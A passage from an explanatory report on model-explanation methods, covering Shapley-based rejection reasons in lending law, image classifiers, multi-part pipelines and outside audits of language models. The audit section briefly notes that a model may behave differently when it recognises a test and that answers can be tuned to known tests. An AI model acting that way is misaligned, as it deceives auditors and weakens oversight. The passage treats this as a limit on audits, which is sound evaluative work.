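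Karvonen and colleagues also used the results of CHIVE investigations to train models to predict the effects of edits to their own prompts. A trained model answers with a single "yes" or "no", while testing the edit experimentally would take 30 new responses. But the training data came from thousands of investigations, and being sure of a prediction still requires running the experiment.

### Checking and rebuilding

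The computation for a single run doesn't include the work of checking whether its result is accurate enough. Lundberg and colleagues count this as an extra burden of sampling methods, since users must check that the estimates have converged. Exact tree algorithms need no such check, and QuadraSHAP fixes its number of points in advance.

Checking the accuracy of integrated gradients takes almost no computation. The scores should add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline, so any gap is approximation error. For the loan model f = ab, averaging the gradients at 50 evenly spaced points that start at the baseline gives income and debt 0.49 each. The total is 0.98 instead of 1, and using more points would shrink the gap. The check doesn't work for KernelSHAP, because its regression forces the scores to have the right total however noisy they are. Users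 have to rely on repeated runs or an uncertainty estimate instead.

Model-specific methods have to be adapted to new architectures, whereas query-only methods such as KernelSHAP run on them unchanged. VeriSHAP needs a rule for passing ranges through each type of layer, and the rules work better for some layers than for others. On the mushroom data, it took 25 seconds to find exact values for a network with ReLU units but 670 seconds for one with tanh units, which follow a smooth curve. LRP needed new rules for transformers and will need more when developers introduce other operations.

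Whether a model-specific algorithm is worth developing depends on how many people will use it. If a processor costs five cents an hour, the two days that query-based methods would have needed for the kidney data would cost about $2.40, and the three years for pairs of features about $1,300. Either sum is less than the cost of the engineering time needed to invent TreeSHAP. But the algorithm is now part of widely used software, so a bank that uses a tree model gets the savings without having to develop the algorithm. A team with an unusual architecture would have to develop its own, and for a few hundred explanations it would probably spend less by running more queries.

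## Which method suits which setting

A bank that writes rejection letters has full access to its own model and a legal duty to give accurate reasons. An outside auditor of a commercial language model may have only an account and a token budget. They need different methods, partly because they have different levels of access and partly because they are asking different questions.

### Rejection letters from tree models

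In the United States, a lender that rejects an application must send the applicant an adverse action notice that gives the principal reasons or tells her that she can ask for them. The rule is part of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness is unclear, such as the age of a car. It doesn't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

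The interpretation describes two acceptable methods but does not require any particular one. Both identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for either applicants who only just passed or all applicants. They are easy to apply to a scorecard, which assigns points to each factor. A model that sums 500 trees does not assign points to individual factors, so the lender needs an attribution method.

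This duty remains, although federal policy has changed since 2025. In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew its 2022 and 2023 circulars on how the duty applies to complex algorithms. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB withdrew 67 documents in the notice without questioning the content of any of them.

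In April 2026, the CFPB also amended Regulation B to remove the "effects test", taking the position that the Act does not make lenders liable for disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a protected group without intent to discriminate. The change took effect on July 21 (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026), and legal challenges were still under way in late August (Ballard Spahr, *Mortgage Banking Update*, 2026). CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* still lists adverse action notices among its topics, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the amendment left the notification requirements in place.

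### A bank's procedure

As their case study, Shanklin and colleagues used a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, compare the declined applicant D with an approved reference applicant A and divide the difference between their scores among the factors. They use baseline Shapley values, with A as the baseline. With two factors, the contribution of the first is

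E₁ = ½{[f(x₁ᴰ, x₂ᴰ) − f(x₁ᴬ, x₂ᴰ)] + [f(x₁ᴰ, x₂ᴬ) − f(x₁ᴬ, x₂ᴬ)]}.

In the loan model f = ab, suppose an applicant has low income and high debt, and the reference applicant has neither problem. The first bracket is 0 − 0 and the second is 0 − 1, so low income contributes −1/2. High debt also contributes −1/2, so the letter should name both.

This calculation only needs the model's outputs, even though the bank can read every tree. With ten factors and one reference applicant, it takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 model calls, so the bank can easily compute exact values. If each factor is a single feature, interventional TreeSHAP with the reference applicant as background data gives the same values faster. Default TreeSHAP is a poor choice for these letters because it uses no reference applicant and its scores depend on the order of the splits. LIME fits a linear model near the declined applicant, and Nair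 and colleagues point out that such a model may be wrong about an approved applicant who is far away.

Letters usually describe groups of related features, such as "revolving credit", and the bank should form these groups before it calculates the contributions. Suppose that low income, a high card balance and heavy use of the card limit together raise the log-odds of default by 6, but have no effect unless all three are present. A late payment adds 3.5 on its own. If the bank calculates a contribution for each feature separately, the first three get 2 each, so the two card features total 4 and rank ahead of the late payment. If it instead always switches the two card features together, they count as one factor. That factor and income then get 3 each, and the card features rank behind the late payment.

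*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives another reason for grouping features. Card utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so changing only one of the three creates a record that no applicant could have.

### The reference applicant

The choice of reference applicant can change the main reason in the letter. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her available revolving credit. Her largest disadvantage was the delinquency when she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. With the same record and model, it was her revolving credit use when she was compared with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like hers and who used 27% of their credit on average.

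Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold, because the letter should explain where the applicant fell short of it. This also fits the first of the CFPB's two methods. Nair and colleagues discuss several options, including the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, but their example uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. Few real applicants are likely to match that profile, and using it can make a factor look important even if the applicant already met the usual standard on it.

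Even with a good reference, Shapley values may not identify the most useful correction. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation raise the log-odds by 4, but only in combination. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 each, so a letter listing the two largest contributions names delinquency and inquiries. But correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If that figure was a reporting error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

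Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem, but if either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, changing only one has no effect, so the letter would mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues do not choose between the two rankings. A bank could calculate both and look for factors that are high in one and missing from the other. In the paper's example, a letter with four reasons would name all the factors, so the problem comes partly from listing only two.

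State law may make corrections more important. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) describes a law that takes effect in January 2027, although a federal court order temporarily restricts its enforcement. After an adverse automated decision, consumers will be able to see the personal data behind it, correct errors and request a human review where commercially reasonable. Federal notices can meet the law's disclosure requirements if they contain everything the state requires.

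A bank should distinguish the reasons for a rejection from the facts that best predict default. Suppose an applicant's estimated risk of default is 10% based on the rest of her record and 20% once her card use is included. Her odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25. Sudjianto and Burakov call the logarithm of this factor, 0.81, the conditional weight of evidence. It measures the evidence about default that card use adds to the rest of the record. They stress that it is not an adverse action reason, because a rejection letter has to explain how the model scored the applicant.

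### Models simple enough to read

A bank can avoid many of these difficulties with an additive model, whose score is a sum of separate contributions. If factor k has the weight bₖ, its share of the difference between the two applicants is

Eₖ = bₖ(xₖᴰ − xₖᴬ),

whatever the order in which the factors change. The bank's artificial neuron works this way if it is treated as a score, a + b, with a cutoff of 1.5. Against a reference applicant with high income and low debt, an applicant with neither loses 1 point for income and 1 for debt. Approval requires both conditions, but the score itself contains no interaction, so it is much easier to explain than the decision. The choice of reference still matters.

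Additive models can lose accuracy when the effect of one factor depends on others. Sudjianto and Burakov describe traditional scorecards in which 85% utilisation has the same weight of evidence for someone with fifteen years of credit history and no missed payments as for someone with two years of history and recent missed payments. Boosted trees can distinguish these cases. A compromise is to allow interactions only between pairs of factors. Ten factors form 45 pairs. Nair and colleagues' method needs four evaluations per pair, or 180 in total, compared with 1,024 for an unrestricted model.

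Rudin's argument for interpretable models is strongest where the features already have clear meanings and the decision has legal consequences, as in banking. A bank should therefore train an interpretable model first and measure how much accuracy it would lose by using it. Interpretable models are rarely an option for photographs or free text.

### Comparing and replacing models

Suppose the bank is considering replacing its trees with a neural network and wants to know whether the network uses income and debt differently. The bank needs the same kind of explanation for both models. Default TreeSHAP results for the trees would not be comparable with KernelSHAP results for the network, because the two methods can give different explanations even for models with identical outputs.

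The simplest solution is to use one model-agnostic method, with the same background data and settings, on both models. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that crowd workers without technical training could use LIME's explanations to choose which of two models would generalise better to new data. The bank can also use different algorithms if they calculate the same quantity, such as interventional TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the network. This removes the sampling noise from the tree model's explanations.

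Explanations in the same format can differ in quality. LIME might fit one model almost perfectly but account for only two thirds of the variation in the other, and both bar charts would look equally reliable. The bank should report the fit next to each chart, and repeat any noisy calculation to check that the difference between the models is larger than the difference between runs.

The bank should compare the two models' decisions before comparing their explanations. If the models disagree on 200 of 10,000 past applications, those 200 are the best cases to explain first. They show where the replacement would affect customers, and explaining them takes a fiftieth of the computation needed to explain all 10,000. The other 9,800 cases still matter because the models can agree on them for different reasons, which may lead to different decisions when the mix of applicants changes.

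### Image models in development

Methods that use a model's internals are the better choice for developers making a first search for problems in an image classifier, because they can read its gradients and usually need to look through many images. Suppose a hospital's chest X-ray classifier has learned to recognise a marker that one ward puts in the corner of its images. Checking 10,000 images by covering each cell of a 7 by 7 grid takes 50 forward passes per image, or 500,000 in total. Using either gradients or Grad-CAM on the same images takes about as much compute as 30,000 forward passes.

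The developers should choose a method that suits their architecture and has passed the weight-scrambling test, which rules out guided backpropagation. Even a good heatmap only suggests that the marker matters. To test this, the developers can erase the marker from images that have it and paste it into images that don't. If the diagnoses change, the developers have found a real fault and can use the edited images as additional training data.

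Some faults don't show up in heatmaps. For example, if the classifier relies on the overall brightness produced by one scanner, no region of the image is responsible. The developers would have to think of this themselves and test it by changing the brightness of whole images. If they were testing another company's classifier through an online service, they would also have to run the first search by querying the classifier, probably on a few hundred images instead of 10,000.

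### Systems with several parts

Many systems combine a model with search, other software or human judgement, so even an exact explanation of the model may reveal little about the final outcome. The CFPB's interpretation addresses this problem in lending. If an applicant passes the credit score but a loan officer rejects her, the reasons the lender gives must come from the officer's review, even if the score used the same factors. If her score falls into a grey area and the officer rejects her, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. If a fixed rule rejects everyone with a past bankruptcy, the rejection letter must name the bankruptcy.

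Software pipelines can also lack a gradient from input to output. Suppose the bank has an assistant that tells customers whether they are likely to qualify for a loan. It searches the bank's policy pages and passes the results to a language model, which writes the answer. The search returns a list of pages, and a small change in the question either changes that list or doesn't, so there is no gradient through the search from the answer back to the question. Model-agnostic methods still work because they treat the whole pipeline as one function. Rauba and colleagues designed their token-replacement method for any system whose outputs vary from run to run.

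Querying the whole pipeline can show that a detail in the input affects the answer, but not which component is responsible. Suppose the assistant answers "no" in 27 of 30 runs when a customer mentions being self-employed, and in 6 of 30 when she doesn't. Either the language model reacts to the word or the search finds different pages because of it. An engineer who can replace the search results can test these explanations by running the message that mentions self-employment with the pages found for the other message, and vice versa.

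| Question to the language model | Pages found for "self-employed" | Pages found without the word |
|---|---|---|
| mentions self-employment | 27 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| does not mention it | 26 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

In this invented case, almost all of the effect comes from the pages, and the fault may be an outdated policy document. The experiment applies activation patching to a pipeline, replacing search results instead of activations. The engineer needs the system's logs and the ability to rerun one stage, but does not need access to the language model's internals. If the effect had come from the language model instead, and the bank ran an open-weight model, the engineer could have continued with gradients and patching inside the model.

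### Outside audits of language models

Auditors of closed language models can usually query them but cannot look inside them. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that query access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their conclusions depend on those guesses. A developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors also cannot test a model separately from the filters around it, so a system may appear safe only because of a filter that the developer could later remove.

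Most of the extra techniques that Casper and colleagues want to make possible serve purposes other than explanation. With gradients, an auditor can search much more efficiently for prompts that cause failures. By training the model further, she can check for dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally show. The argument for access would therefore be strong even without current tools for reading activations, which added little on average in recent audit experiments.

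*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favourable to queries, regarding them as the minimum for an informative audit and pointing out that they carry fewer risks than deeper access. Its claim that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice is too strong, because they are guaranteed only for the model version and prompts the auditor tested. A developer can update the model the next day, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

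The main security objection to deeper access is that someone could steal the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues answer this objection with "de facto white-box" access, which prevents the parameters from being copied. In their comparison, it allows every attack, interpretability method and fine-tuning test that full access does. The developer could provide it through a special programming interface or in a secure research facility, with legal penalties for leaks. Some risk remains, because detailed outputs can still reveal something about a model's design.

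Trade secrets are a greater obstacle to what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Competitors could learn a lot from this material, but so could auditors, who would have a much better idea of which behaviours to test if they knew what data a model learned from. For some audits, this information may well be more useful than activations.

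The European Union's AI Act leaves open how deep an investigation may go. Article 91 lets the European Commission request documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That phrase seems broad enough to include activations and gradients, though the article does not name them. Source code alone would reveal little about how a language model reaches its answers, since most of what the model has learned is in its parameters.

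How much access an auditor needs depends on her question. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a request for legal advice. If changing the client's name changes the answers, the auditor has found a possible problem using queries alone. Checking whether a model has any hidden loyalty is a much broader question, so deeper access and information about training are worth asking for. In either case, the audit report should state what access the auditor had and which methods she used. Casper and colleagues consider this necessary for interpreting the results, because a finding of no problems means little if readers don't know what the auditor was able to examine.

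### The settings compared

| Setting | Access | Suitable methods | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection letters from a tree model | full | baseline Shapley values or interventional TreeSHAP, with a reference near the passing mark | another reference would give a different main reason |
| Credit model simple enough to read | full | contributions read from the model | lower accuracy where factors interact |
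| Comparing models of different kinds | outputs of both | one attribution method with the same background data | noise or a poor fit looks like a difference between models |
| Image model in development | full | Grad-CAM or integrated gradients, then edited images | the map shows the image's structure more than the network's reasons |
| System with several parts | outputs, logs and single stages | changes to the input and to each stage's results | explaining a part that did not cause the outcome |
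| Audit of a closed language model | answers only | prompt edits and token replacement, with repeated answers | missing a behaviour that nobody thought to test |
| Audit with secure access to internals | everything except copying the parameters | the same, plus gradients, patching and further training | following false leads from tools that read activations |

### Using both kinds of method

In several of these settings, the best approach is to use one method to identify a possible cause, then test it with an experiment on inputs. Suppose the bank uses an open-weight language model to assess applications with 30 fields, and suspects that some pair of fields jointly affects the model's answers. Testing each of the 435 pairs with 30 answers takes 13,050 answers. If gradients or RelP narrow the search to five fields, only ten pairs remain, and testing them takes 300 answers.

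The bank should decide before the test how large an effect would count, and run the test on applications it did not use to choose the fields. It should also test some pairs the tool ranked low, because a gradient can be zero for a field that matters a great deal. If the low-ranked pairs affect the answers as often as the high-ranked ones, the tool has not saved any work. When changing a suspected field has no effect, the bank should try changing it together with a possible substitute before ruling it out.

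An experiment like this can make even an unreliable tool useful, because a description of activations that names the wrong cause does little harm if someone first tests it with a few dollars' worth of edited prompts. But changing the input can only confirm claims about behaviour. The bank would have to change an attention head's activations to test a suggestion from the tool that the head carries the applicant's postcode.

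Sometimes the bank runs the experiment first. If changing the postcode changes the model's answers, the bank knows that there is a fault but not how to repair it. Its engineers can then use patching to find the components that carry information about the postcode, alter them or retrain the model, and repeat the experiment.

In an audit, different people can carry out the two steps. An auditor with secure access to the model's internals might use gradients to find a prompt that makes the model reveal private data. A regulator with an ordinary account can then send that prompt and see the failure without having to trust the tool that found it.
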